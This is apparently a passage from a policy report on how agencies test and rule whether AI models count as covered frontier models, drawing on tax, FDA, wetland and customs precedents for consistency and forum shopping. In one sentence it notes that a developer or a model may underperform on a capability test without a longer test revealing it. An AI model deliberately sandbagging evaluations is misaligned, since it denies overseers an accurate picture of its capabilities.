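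(0.31 × 0.69) + (0.69 × 0.31) ≈ 0.43.

So two equally able models get different answers about 4 times in 10, even though the agency treated them identically. With 1,000 tasks, the average is 480 successes and the standard deviation is 15.8. The model would have to score (499.5 − 480) ÷ 15.8 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 11% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes, starting with 41 tasks, the number in the benchmark used for Kimi K3.

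| Number of tasks | Chance that the 48% model is found covered | Chance that two such models get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40% | 48% |
| 200 | 31% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Real tests are usually less precise than this, because their tasks resemble each other. All 41 tasks in the Kimi K3 benchmark, for example, involve flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so a model that knows that engine well will do better on many of them. Repeating each task five times makes the score on those tasks more reliable, but it doesn't show how the model would do against other software.

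At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, running 1,000 tasks once would cost about $10,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Writing 1,000 varied tasks that developers haven't seen would probably be much harder. Adding tasks also reduces only the error due to chance. A developer or a model may underperform on a test, and a longer test would not necessarily reveal it.

### When the threshold moves

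So far the threshold has stayed at 50%. But the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the American framework reportedly requires "state-of-the-art" capabilities, so the capability needed to qualify rises whenever someone releases a better model. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, favours a moving definition because it keeps the category small. She cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, whereas lawmakers had meant to cover a handful.

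The level of capability that sets a model apart can change very quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation "The Last Ones". By the summer, UK AISI and CAISI listed four publicly released closed models that had completed it, and Kimi K3 had done so in one of ten attempts. AISI then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run, while a version of GPT-5.6, the model whose launch officials had restricted in June, failed every time.

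Suppose an agency counts a model as state of the art if it can handle hacking tasks at least half as long as the leading model can. Today's leader will drop out of the category once the length of the longest task models can handle has doubled. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the doubling time was eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too. An agency that planned in November for a ruling to last eight months would have had to revise its plan by spring.

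Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best models anyone can download scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

If the threshold moves with the frontier, a ruling that a model is not covered becomes safer over time, as long as the developer leaves the model alone. A ruling that it is covered goes out of date as the frontier advances. With a fixed threshold, a ruling that the model is not covered becomes doubtful, because cheaper computing and better tools written by others can raise its score even though its weights stay the same. A model that scored 45% in March might score 55% a year later.

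### Retesting close calls

An agency could retest models that score near the threshold. Suppose it starts with 200 tasks and gives 1,000 new ones to any model that scores between 45% and 55%. The model with a 48% success rate would need the second test about 80% of the time. Its overall chance of being wrongly covered would fall from 31% to about 11%, roughly the same as if every model had taken the long test. A model with a 35% success rate would need the second test about once in 500 cases, so the agency would spend most of its effort on models whose status was in doubt.

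AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or stops changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The saving would be smaller if an agency had planned fewer runs. The agency would also have to fix the stopping rule in advance so that nobody could end the test when the score suited them.

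Some models will be so close to the line that no affordable test can separate them from it. The agency then has to decide which mistake it would rather make. It could cover every model unless there is strong evidence that its success rate is below 50%, for example by clearing only those that score about 47% or less on 1,000 tasks. A model exactly at the threshold would then be cleared only about once in 20 tests, but the model with a 48% success rate would be covered about two-thirds of the time. That error rate seems acceptable if coverage means a short review, but much less so if it means years of audits.

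### Expiry dates and conditions

A ruling can also lapse on a fixed date. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, sets no expiry date or timetable for retesting. An expiry date is useful because it allows for changes outside the developer's control, such as stronger rivals or cheaper computing. However, it makes the developer of an unchanged model repeat the process, possibly with the same result. If the first score was far from the threshold, the agency could reduce this burden by renewing the ruling after a short test.

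Conditions work better for changes that the developer makes itself. A ruling could lapse if the developer:

- adds more than a stated amount of training;
- gives the model tools that the agency didn't test;
- lets users spend far more tokens on a task than the test allowed;
- publishes the weights, after which anyone can do all of these things.

A developer can check each of these without running a capability test, so it knows when to come back. This also lets AI law adopt a fair version of the tax rule on misstated facts. A developer that hid a month of extra training should lose its protection from the day that training began. If the developer described everything correctly and a later test gives a higher score, the new answer should apply only from then on.

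The agency needs to attach both conditions and an expiry date to its ruling. The expiry date is needed because a model could meet every condition for two years while other people found much better ways to use it. But a developer could also double its model's abilities a week after getting a one-year ruling, so an expiry date alone isn't enough.

### Compute as a first filter

Most models don't need this testing because they are nowhere near the threshold. An agency could use training compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which of them are covered. Developers would then know before training whether to expect a test.

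The filter has to be much lower than a threshold that decides coverage by itself, because letting in a weak model wastes one test, while leaving out a dangerous model means nobody tests it. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, mentions Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so a similar saving on a larger model would cut its training compute from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which a filter at 10²⁵ would catch but one at 10²⁶ would miss.

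American investment rules already use different compute thresholds for different requirements. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals with Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and the rules prohibit certain deals above 10²⁵. The prohibition starts at 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological data, since a specialised model can be dangerous with less training. If regulators use compute to decide which models to test for hacking ability, they might likewise need a lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code.

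Even a low compute threshold can miss a small model distilled from a powerful one, or a model its developer designed to stay below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them. An agency that used compute only as a filter could revive the idea with little effort by testing any model distilled from a covered one, regardless of its own compute. Many of those small models would be too weak to cover, and the agency could clear them after the first 200 tasks.

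## Are like cases treated alike, and what happens when they are not?

Test results depend partly on luck, so two equally able models can get different answers even from a careful agency. This can also happen because officials changed their minds between the two requests or because two offices read the same rule differently, and a longer test won't fix either of those problems. Tax, medical and wetland regulators in the United States have all faced complaints that they treated similar cases differently, and some of the companies that lost out have persuaded a court to intervene.

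### IBM and the Univac telegram

In the early 1950s, the United States charged a 10% tax on sales and leases of business machines. IBM and Remington Rand, the two main makers of large computers, both paid it. On 13 April 1955, Remington Rand asked the IRS to rule that some of its Univac machines were exempt. The IRS agreed two days later in a short telegram.

IBM learned of the ruling from its customers. In July it sent the IRS a letter headed "Urgent! Please Expedite", requesting the same ruling for its Type 604, which matched the Univac machines in every important respect. The IRS did not answer for more than two years. IBM kept paying the tax, while Remington Rand paid nothing on new sales and received a refund of more than $86,000 for earlier ones.

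By May 1957 the IRS had concluded that computers were taxable. It told Remington Rand in advance, offered it a meeting and let its exemption run until the end of January 1958. IBM got no warning before the IRS wrote in November 1957 that IBM's machines were taxable, for the past as well as the future. IBM had to pay the tax for the same six years in which Remington Rand had been exempt on the same kind of machine.

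IBM sued to recover about $13.3 million in taxes. It admitted that the law taxed its computers and argued only that it had been treated unequally. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965), the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government, ruled for IBM by three votes to one.

The judges relied on a section of the tax code that lets the IRS choose whether a ruling applies to the past. They held that the IRS had to choose fairly, which meant considering how a ruling would affect other taxpayers in the same position. The IRS had excused Remington Rand from six years of tax and had no good reason to refuse IBM. IBM didn't have to prove that it had lost sales or that anyone at the IRS had meant to harm it.

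The court kept the decision narrow. It accepted the settled rule that one taxpayer can't rely on another's private ruling. IBM won because it had promptly asked for its own ruling and was entitled to a fair answer. A company that had heard about the telegram and simply stopped paying would probably have lost.

Chief Judge Cowen, who dissented, found the delay inexcusable but thought only Congress could provide a remedy. In 1956 the Senate voted to let taxpayers rely on unpublished rulings given to others, but the House never acted on the proposal. Cowen also pointed out that IBM had passed on about $11.1 million of the tax to its customers and had offered no evidence of a lost sale. His point about Congress is serious, but his point about lost sales is weaker because customers who choose a cheaper rival seldom explain why.

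Later courts have generally applied the IBM decision only to taxpayers who had asked for their own ruling. In 2012 the IRS announced that it would not follow the decision, according to The Tax Adviser (2012), so a taxpayer who wants the same treatment as IBM will probably have to sue for it.

The case is still a useful warning about delay, because most of the harm came from the IRS answering one company in two days and the other in more than two years. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the EU's procedure for exceptions sets a deadline for an answer, so a developer could fall months behind a rival without receiving an unfavourable decision.

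### One product, two FDA offices

The FDA reviews drugs in one centre and medical devices in another. In the 1990s, it was reviewing four injectable products that make ultrasound pictures of the heart clearer. All four consisted of gas in microscopic capsules, which reflect sound waves. The drug centre was reviewing three, and the device centre was reviewing the fourth, FS069, made by Molecular Biosystems.

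The drug centre asked for much more evidence than the device centre did. It required DuPont Merck, one of the companies, to test its product's safety on more than 500 people, while the device centre required about 300 for FS069. It also wanted human trials showing that DuPont Merck's images were accurate, whereas the device centre accepted a study on dogs. DuPont Merck estimated its extra costs at $1.5 million or more, and Sonus, a much smaller company, estimated that its clinical studies had cost over $3 million more.

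The difference in treatment developed over several years. In 1987 the FDA agreed to review an earlier Molecular Biosystems product as a device, perhaps because the product originally came with equipment for preparing the injection. In 1992 Sonus suggested that its own product was a drug, and the FDA agreed. The FDA later considered moving Molecular Biosystems' products to the drug centre, but the company objected, and in March 1996 the FDA decided not to. The competitors learned of that decision only after they had gone to court.

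In *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), Judge Paul Friedman of the federal district court in Washington found the four products identical in every way that mattered. They probably met the legal definitions of both a drug and a device, so the FDA could regulate them as either. But it could not send them down "two separate tracks, one more treacherous than the other" without a reason, and it hadn't given one. The judge ruled within days of hearing the arguments, on the day Molecular Biosystems expected a decision on its product. He stopped all four reviews until the FDA answered the competitors' complaints.

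He left the choice of category to the FDA. On 28 July the agency announced that it would regulate all the products as drugs, as Diagnostic Imaging reported in *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. The FDA approved FS069 under the name Optison nearly a year after an expert panel recommended it, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

The correction hurt Molecular Biosystems, although the company had relied in good faith on what the FDA told it. Judge Friedman acknowledged that stopping the reviews would seriously harm the company, which depended on this one line of products. He still thought the public interest favoured equal treatment, partly because patients might otherwise receive a product that had passed easier tests than its competitors had.

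The FDA went on treating all such imaging products as drugs for two decades, and eventually took uniformity too far. In 2017 it warned Genus, the maker of Vanilla SilQ, that the company was selling a drug as a device. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that a court rejected this because Vanilla SilQ, unlike other products of its kind, doesn't interact chemically with the body. The FDA had cited the Bracco case in its defence, but the court thought that dispute had arisen in a different context, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court Decides FDA Can’t Regulate Device as Drug* (2019). An agency can therefore also break the law by treating products alike when they differ in a legally important way.

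### Thirty-eight offices and one definition

Two companies or four products are too few to show how often an agency treats like cases differently. Wetland law provides many more cases. Under the Clean Water Act, a landowner who wants to fill in a wetland needs a federal permit if the wetland counts as part of the "waters of the United States". The Army Corps of Engineers decides whether it does by issuing a jurisdictional determination. Like a coverage determination for an AI model, this covers only whether the federal rules apply, and the permit decision comes later.

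The Corps has 38 district offices, all applying the same regulations. For *Waters and Wetlands* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials in 16 of them. The regulations cover wetlands "adjacent" to other regulated waters, and the officials had different ways of deciding what that meant:

- The Jacksonville office regulated almost every wetland within 200 feet of other regulated water. The Philadelphia office generally excluded wetlands more than 500 feet away, and the Portland and Sacramento offices had no set distance.
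- The Galveston office generally regulated any wetland in the 100-year floodplain, the area with about a 1% chance of flooding in a given year. The Chicago office ignored the floodplain.
- The Chicago and Buffalo offices would regulate a wetland behind one barrier, such as a dike or a dune. The Omaha and Rock Island offices would regulate one behind two.

Individual officials differed too. One in Portland said that if he asked three colleagues to find the high-water mark of the same river, he would probably get three different answers.

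Before 2001 these differences seldom mattered, because the Corps regulated nearly any water that migrating birds might use. That year the Supreme Court ruled that use by migrating birds was not enough to justify regulating a water, so the districts had to rely on words such as "adjacent" that nobody had defined precisely. Headquarters hoped to limit inconsistency, so it told them to keep their local practices and not invent new ones, but this also preserved the existing differences.

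Only 3 of the 16 offices had made written descriptions of their practices public. At the other 13, landowners mostly had to learn the practices by talking to officials or hiring a consultant who already knew them.

GAO called it "unclear" whether the offices' differences affected outcomes, because officials weigh many factors together. An office that ignores floodplains might still regulate the same wetland for another reason. GAO therefore recommended a survey of all 38 districts.

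### What a model learned from past decisions

Twenty years later, Greenhill, Druckenmiller and colleagues examined the outcomes themselves. For *Machine Learning Predicts Which Rivers, Streams, and Wetlands the Clean Water Act Regulates* (Science, 2024), they trained a neural network on about 150,000 determinations that the Corps made between August 2015 and May 2022. The inputs for each site were aerial photographs, maps of wetlands and streams, data on soil, climate and elevation, the district the site was in, and the version of the federal rule that applied.

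The network correctly predicted the Corps' decision for 79% of the sites held back for testing. The Corps had found about 35% of those sites to be regulated, so always guessing "not regulated" would have been right about 65% of the time. Given one regulated site and one unregulated site, the network gave the regulated one the higher score about 85% of the time. Its predictions were more than 95% accurate for the roughly one quarter of sites where it was most confident.

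Inconsistency by the Corps can't explain all of the other 21%, because officials visited about half of the sites and saw things that weren't in the network's data. At the site of a planned gravel plant in Ohio, for example, an engineer found small drainage channels that tree cover may have hidden from the air, and concluded that the federal rules applied. Greenhill and colleagues also note that applicants usually send in maps and photographs, which the network wasn't given.

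The researchers found sharp differences in the Corps' decisions at the boundaries between districts. There is no reason to expect river valleys or soil types to change regularly at these boundaries, although some may. When asked why districts differed, policymakers gave no single clear explanation.

Officials were also less likely to visit sites far from a district office. The Corps found 46% of the sites it visited to be regulated, compared with 26% of those it did not. Part of the gap arises because officials choose to visit the harder cases, and because visits were rarer during the pandemic, when a narrower rule was in force. But a visit can also turn up evidence that officials would miss at a desk, so whether a site is found to be regulated may depend slightly on its distance from the office. An AI agency could create a similar effect by testing one company's models more intensively than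 another's, since more intensive testing tends to uncover more of a model's abilities.

Changes to the rule had a much larger effect than any of this. From 2006, the Corps applied an approach based on the Supreme Court case Rapanos, and in 2020 the first Trump administration replaced it with a narrower rule. Using their network, the researchers estimated that the narrower rule reduced the regulated share of the country's streams from 67% to 46%, and of its wetlands from 52% to 27%. UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers works, gives the loss as 690,000 miles of streams. In Resources Radio's *Mapping Waters of the United States Using New Tools*, Hannah Druckenmiller compared the 35 million acres of wetlands that lost protection to the area of Wisconsin or Florida.

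The Corps returned to the broader approach in 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed it again in 2023, and the government proposed another definition in November 2025. Two owners of similar wetlands could therefore have received opposite answers a year apart without any official making a mistake. Anyone checking for unequal treatment has to compare decisions made under the same version of the rule.

The researchers suggest that the Corps could use their network to find decisions that differ greatly from its predictions and review them again. An AI agency, which might decide on a few dozen models a year, would have too few cases to do this or to reveal a pattern like the one at the district boundaries. Outsiders would therefore have to judge its consistency from the reasons it gave in individual cases.

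### Why a wetland decision can go to court

Three companies that dug peat in Minnesota wanted to expand onto 530 adjacent acres. In 2012 the Corps decided that wetlands there fell under federal law because of their connection to the Red River of the North, about 120 miles away. The companies appealed within the Corps and lost, then sued.

The government argued that the companies had sued too early, because they could still apply for a permit and challenge the result, or dig without one and defend themselves if the government took action. The Supreme Court rejected both suggestions in *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co* (2016). A company that dug without a permit would risk serious civil and criminal penalties. The opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) also cites a study in which the average applicant for this kind of permit spent 788 days and more than $270,000.

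American courts can generally review an agency's action only once it is final. To be final, an action must complete the agency's decision-making on the question, and it must either settle someone's rights or duties or have legal consequences. The Corps accepted that its determination met the first condition, so the dispute was about the second.

The Corps' determinations last for five years, and under a 1989 agreement they also bind the Environmental Protection Agency, which shares responsibility for enforcing the law. A favourable determination therefore protects a landowner from action by either agency for that time. The Court reasoned that an unfavourable determination denies the landowner this protection, which is a legal consequence, so the landowner can challenge it. The Court reached this conclusion even though the Corps could revise a determination if it received new information.

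All eight justices agreed on the result but not on how much the 1989 agreement mattered. Justice Kagan considered it central. Justice Ginsburg would have allowed the lawsuit without it, because the determination was definitive and had an immediate practical effect. The government said it could cancel the agreement at any time. This worried Justice Kennedy, because landowners would then lose the certainty that made a determination worth having.

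The more firmly an agency commits to an answer, the easier that answer is to challenge in court, so officials who want to avoid lawsuits may prefer vague or non-binding answers. Emily Bremer, a law professor, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Finality and the Virtues of Jurisdictional Declarations* that it would be a shame if the agencies responded that way. A binding answer settles the basic question before anyone spends money on the permit process, and it saves the agencies, the courts and the landowner time.

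### Could an AI developer sue?

If the director of the National Security Agency has finished considering the question and tells a developer that its unreleased model is a covered frontier model, the decision probably meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet. The scheme is voluntary, so the finding doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. As far as the public knows, a developer whose model is not covered gets no promise of protection either, so an unfavourable finding doesn't take away a legal benefit, whereas the finding against the peat companies did.

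The developer could reply that the practical effects are serious, because officials have restricted models before and customers may treat the label as a warning. Justice Ginsburg's approach would support this argument, but no other justice joined her opinion. Based on what is public, a court would probably dismiss the case. The order's statement that it creates no enforceable rights would not necessarily decide the case, because the developer would be suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions.

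The developer would have a stronger case if the finding started to have legal effects elsewhere. The Commerce Department might require an export licence for every covered model, or the government might promise in the framework not to restrict a model for six months after finding that it isn't covered. Six months is much shorter than five years, but the Court relied mainly on the fact that the government had bound itself, not on for how long.

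A designation under the EU's AI Act is easier to challenge. It imposes legal duties backed by fines, so it clearly has legal consequences in the American court's sense, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's General Court. The developer could also challenge a decision rejecting its argument for an exception. A rival would find it harder to challenge another developer's exemption, because that decision is not addressed to the rival.

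A developer complaining of unequal treatment also has to know how the agency treated someone else. IBM learned this from its customers, and the ultrasound companies knew from public announcements that a similar product was going through the device centre. Suppose the European Commission exempts a rival's model and then rejects nearly identical arguments from the start-up in Lyon. The exemption may not appear on the Commission's public list, and the rival's benchmark results may be confidential, so the start-up might never learn that it has a strong complaint. In the United States, a developer would have the same problem, and the threshold itself would be classified.

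If a developer proved unequal treatment, a court or agency would have to decide how to correct it. The Court of Claims gave IBM the generous answer too, which was reasonable for a tax because the mistake cost only money. But if an agency has wrongly cleared a model that can help people attack hospitals, clearing a second one would increase the danger. It would be better to choose one standard and apply it to both models, as the FDA did in 1997.

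Stopping everything in the meantime would be a poor solution for AI, though. Optison was still worth selling after a delay of nearly a year, but an AI model delayed that long may be well behind its competitors. The agency could instead place both models under the same temporary conditions, such as a release limited to trusted partners, and settle the standard within a few weeks.

### When a different answer is justified

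Agencies often reply that the cases were not alike, and sometimes they are right. Officials in the Rock Island district told GAO that they didn't use the 100-year floodplain because it stretches several miles from the Mississippi in places, and using it would have meant regulating a great deal of land. In San Francisco, where clay soil makes rainwater run across the surface, officials counted that flow as a connection between wetlands. Corps headquarters argued that complete consistency was impossible in a country with such varied landscapes.

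GAO also found a difference that geography doesn't explain. Chicago and Rock Island are both in Illinois, where farmers drain fields through buried pipes. If a pipe had replaced a natural stream, the Chicago office would treat it as connecting a wetland to regulated water, but the Rock Island office would not, because headquarters had told it not to. The officials GAO interviewed did not mention any reason headquarters had for allowing the difference.

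Agencies also learn, and they should not have to repeat every old mistake. The IRS was right in 1957 that the law taxed computers, and it was entitled to change its mind. Its error was applying the new view to IBM's past sales but not to Remington Rand's. An AI agency that finds a better way to test models should start using it for every developer on the same date. It should also retest models it cleared under the old method if the result might change.

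An outsider can tell learning or a real difference from favouritism only if the agency recorded its reasons when it made the decision. For each model, the record should include:

- the exact version the agency tested, with the tools and the number of tokens it allowed;
- the score and its margin of error;
- the version of the rule and of the test in force on that date;
- the most similar earlier decisions, and why this one had the same or a different result;
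- any extra testing that the agency doesn't normally do, and what prompted it.

Suppose an agency clears one model in March and finds a similar one covered in September. If the record shows that it allowed 10 million tokens for testing in March and 50 million in September, the models may be equally capable. If the agency raised the limit for everyone in June and explained why, it was improving its tests and should retest the first model. If it raised the limit only for the second developer, that developer has good grounds for complaint unless the agency can explain the choice. If the tests were the same and the two scores are within the margin of error, chance alone may explain the different results, and the agency should test both models again.

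The agency should keep an equally full record when it decides that a model is not covered. The developer is unlikely to complain about such a decision, so officials have little reason to explain it carefully. A second GAO report, *Waters and Wetlands* (2005), called in its title for the Army Corps of Engineers to "Better Support Its Decisions for Not Asserting Jurisdiction". The Corps has since made its districts use standard reporting forms, partly in response to GAO's 2004 recommendations. A form helps only if officials write down the facts that decided the case, as the engineer in Ohio did with the drainage channels.

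Much of an AI agency's record would have to stay secret, especially if the threshold were classified. The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposed could still read the full record if they had security clearances. They could take pairs of similar models that got different answers and check whether the record explains why. The agency could then publish how many pairs the assessors could not explain, without naming the models or giving their scores.

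## Can developers choose who answers, or shape the answer?

Similar models can also get different answers because of what their developers do. A developer may be able to choose the office most likely to give a favourable answer, which is forum shopping in the strict sense. It may also wait for a better time to ask, or leave out unfavourable facts. It can also redesign the model so that the rule no longer applies. Redesign is harder to judge, because a developer that removes a dangerous ability has done what the regulator wanted.

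### Customs rulings in the European Union

EU countries share one set of customs duties, but each runs its own customs service. Since 1993 a trader has been able to ask one service how it will classify a product and rely on the answer, called Binding Tariff Information (BTI), throughout the EU.

Suppose a company wants to import €2 million of a new kitchen gadget. The duty will be €40,000 if customs officers put the gadget in a category taxed at 2%, and €160,000 if they put it in one taxed at 8%. The company applies for a ruling in three EU countries. Two choose 8% and the third chooses 2%. The company can then use the 2% ruling at every port in the EU, even in the two countries that chose 8%. The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 2/2008 concerning Binding Tariff Information (BTI)* (2008) calls this BTI "shopping".

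The rules at the time made this easier, because a ruling bound customs officers but not the trader, who didn't have to mention it when importing the goods. The company could ignore the two unfavourable rulings and hope that nobody noticed them.

The main defence was a shared database in which national services had to enter every application and ruling. The Commission told them in its guidelines to check for other applications before they answered. The auditors visited six countries and found that Denmark mostly skipped this check, while Germany and Greece kept no record of it. Germany, Hungary and Slovenia were systematically late in entering their cases. Hungary didn't enter applications it had refused, even those it had refused because the trader was shopping around, so the next country the trader applied to had no warning.

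The EU has since tightened the rules. According to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, a ruling now also binds the trader, who must declare it when importing the goods. It normally lasts three years, down from six at the time of the audit. The application form asks about the trader's other applications for the same goods, and customs annuls a ruling from its first day if the information provided was wrong or incomplete. Anyone can search the rulings online.

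Nobody knows how common shopping was. In 2006, national services withdrew 1,134 rulings, less than 1% of those in force, because the classification was wrong, and many of the errors were probably honest. Germany issued 43% of the EU's rulings that year and Italy issued fewer than Slovenia, but this may reflect national habits more than traders looking for lenient officials. The guidance that the Commission revised in 2025 still includes advice on preventing shopping, so the problem has not disappeared.

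### Ireland's rulings for Apple

Companies have more room to choose in tax, because each EU country has its own corporate tax law. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland issued rulings to two Apple companies that were incorporated there but not resident there for tax. Ireland taxed only the profits of their Irish branches, and the rulings approved Apple's methods for calculating those profits. Those methods left out the profits from the companies' licences to use Apple's intellectual property.

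In 2016 the European Commission decided that the rulings had given Apple illegal state aid (a government advantage for selected companies) from 1991 to 2014. It put the benefit at €13 billion and ordered Ireland to recover it from Apple. Ireland and the two Apple companies challenged the decision, and in 2020 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024) announced the final judgment, which rejected the argument for leaving out the profits. That argument had relied on the companies' head offices being outside Ireland and on decisions that the Apple group made in the United States. The Court agreed with the Commission that the right comparison was between the Irish branches and the head offices of the same two companies, which excluded the work of Apple's American parent.

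The judgment shows the limits of a favourable answer from one authority, because the Irish rulings did not bind the Commission and Apple lost the benefit of them 33 years after the first one. It doesn't establish that Apple asked several countries and picked the most generous. Apple said there had "never been a special deal", according to The Independent's *Ireland ‘will respect’ ruling to claim 13bn euro from Apple*.

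Other companies might not have known they could ask for a tax ruling. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) cites international surveys from 1988 and 2005 that both list Ireland among the few countries without an advance ruling procedure for tax.

Other governments often didn't know about these rulings either. The preamble to a 2015 EU directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, acknowledges a weakness in the old rules: the country that issued a cross-border tax ruling could decide which other countries to tell. The Council of the EU's *Cross-border tax rulings* (2015) announced that countries would have to exchange information on these rulings automatically and that the Commission could build a central directory. The directive also covers non-binding rulings, so a government can't keep one out of the exchange by calling it informal. But the exchange is between governments, so a competitor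 still can't look up a rival's ruling as it can in customs.

### Two American departments and one explosive detector

American exporters of defence-related goods have to work out which department controls their product. The State Department controls military items and generally requires a licence for every destination. The Commerce Department controls items with both civilian and military uses, many of which can go to most countries without a licence. A company that is sure its product belongs with Commerce can ask Commerce to classify it. If it doesn't know which department is responsible, it is supposed to ask State.

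GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests in four years and referred only 40 to the State and Defense Departments for a second opinion. Another 253 appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral.

One company got a Commerce Department classification that let it ship explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. A competitor was exporting the same devices under State Department licences, which slowed its deliveries. The competitor told the State Department, which ruled that the detectors were under its control.

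GAO didn't say whether the first company had chosen Commerce deliberately. The company could have acted in good faith, but its competitor would have lost sales either way. Companies also had reason to prefer Commerce because it answered faster, in a median of 39 days compared with 118 at State. Commerce rejected GAO's findings and denied that it had misclassified anything. Five years later, GAO was still telling Congress that the unclear boundary let exporters, rather than the government, determine which restrictions applied.

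### Could an AI developer choose its authority?

Developers can't choose who answers under the EU's AI Act, because only the Commission decides on exceptions and designations. In the United States, they can approach several offices, including the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and its testing centre, and the White House cyber office. Choosing between offices is useful in customs because one favourable ruling binds every other office, but no American office is publicly known to be able to give an AI developer such a ruling. A developer could get an encouraging result from the testing centre and a restrictive letter from another part of Commerce a week later.

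If the government makes its answers binding, developers will have more reason to look for the office most likely to give the answer they want. Before it does, the government should set up a shared register of requests. It should also ask each developer whether it has already approached anyone else about the same model.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask

A developer also chooses whether to ask. Givati noticed that American taxpayers rarely request advance rulings, although tax experts describe them as indispensable. The IRS issued 1,436 letter rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. In 2007, taxpayers filed 30,869 court cases and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. The comparison is rough, since many of those disputes were about facts rather than a planned transaction, but it suggests that a lot of people were unsure of the law and didn't ask.

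Cost explains only part of this. The IRS charged no fee until 1987, and rulings were fairly rare even before that. Givati argues that asking also weakens the taxpayer's position, mainly because it attracts attention. The IRS audited about 1% of individual tax returns in 2007, but it examines every transaction submitted for a ruling. It audits the largest companies almost every year, but auditors can overlook a doubtful item in a long return, while a ruling request directs them to it.

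A request for a ruling also goes to the agency's best experts. A taxpayer would rather deal with a less expert auditor, who makes more mistakes, because it can appeal those that go against it and keep quiet about those in its favour. The IRS has reason to be stricter in a ruling than in a private audit, because it publishes its rulings and other taxpayers cite them despite the formal ban.

The last disadvantage is less obvious. Suppose a deal will earn a company $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and there is an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the company expects to pay

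0.8 × $80,000 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $68,000,

and to keep $32,000. It could do a different deal instead and keep $40,000. If it asks first and the IRS says $80,000, it will switch to the other deal, and the IRS never has to defend its view in court. If the company has already done the deal, it can't switch. It will go to court, because an expected $32,000 is better than the $20,000 it would keep by accepting the IRS's figure. An IRS that fears losing the case and setting a bad precedent may then give in. By acting first, the company has made its threat to sue believable.

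Givati finds two advantages in asking the IRS for a ruling. Asking removes the risk of a penalty, but the IRS can seldom penalise someone who took a reasonable view of an unclear law. It also lets the taxpayer threaten to drop the deal, which helps only if the IRS would collect less tax from the alternative. Taxpayers do ask when a mistake would be disastrous. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on private foundations and on tax-free spin-offs, where a company gives its shareholders a separate business. A failed spin-off can bring a large tax bill and a lawsuit from the shareholders.

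Publicity may add to the reluctance. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are avoiding rulings because of newer disclosure rules. Lederman found no such effect in American data. But the IRS removes taxpayers' names before publishing rulings, whereas European tax authorities send information about them to other tax authorities that may want a share of the money.

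### Will AI developers ask?

Givati's argument has little bearing on the EU, where a developer above the compute threshold has to notify the Commission and one below it can't request a decision. It applies much better to the voluntary American scheme, where it implies that few developers will ask for a decision unless they expect officials to test their models anyway.

Suppose a developer believes its model is above the threshold. A review would cost it $20 million in delayed sales, and an interruption after release would cost $60 million. If there is a 30% chance that officials will test the model uninvited and interrupt the release, not asking costs an average of $18 million, slightly less than asking. If the chance is 90%, not asking costs an average of $54 million. The NSA's plan to benchmark models whether or not their developers take part should therefore produce more requests than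 appealing to developers' good citizenship would.

The largest laboratories have little to lose by asking whether a model falls under oversight, because officials already watch them closely. A start-up with one product and a promised launch date may ask because learning late that its model is covered could ruin the company. A little-known company close to the threshold is the least likely to ask, and it is also the kind of developer officials know least about.

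Releasing a model without asking first can also put pressure on the government, as going ahead with the deal does in Givati's example. This works less well for a closed model because the developer can still switch it off, as Anthropic had to do with two of its models within hours of Commerce's letter. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so developers of open models have the strongest reason to release first, although their mistakes are the hardest to undo.

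### Choosing the moment and the facts

A developer that asks for a ruling can still choose when to ask. If a rule compares models with the frontier, waiting a few months may be enough to escape it. If a stricter test is coming, asking early may secure an answer under the old one. American landowners had a similar opportunity in 2020, when the government adopted a narrower definition of regulated waters and they could get a determination that was good for five years. An agency can make timing matter less by fixing the stage of training at which developers should apply and by ending old rulings soon after the test changes.

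Developers can also control the timing by withdrawing a request. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers withdrew nearly one in five of their ruling requests to the IRS, an average of about 320 out of 1,652 a year. An AI developer that could withdraw freely might submit a model, learn that the answer would be unfavourable, adjust the model slightly and submit it again. The agency should keep a record of withdrawn requests and treat the next version as a continuation of the same case.

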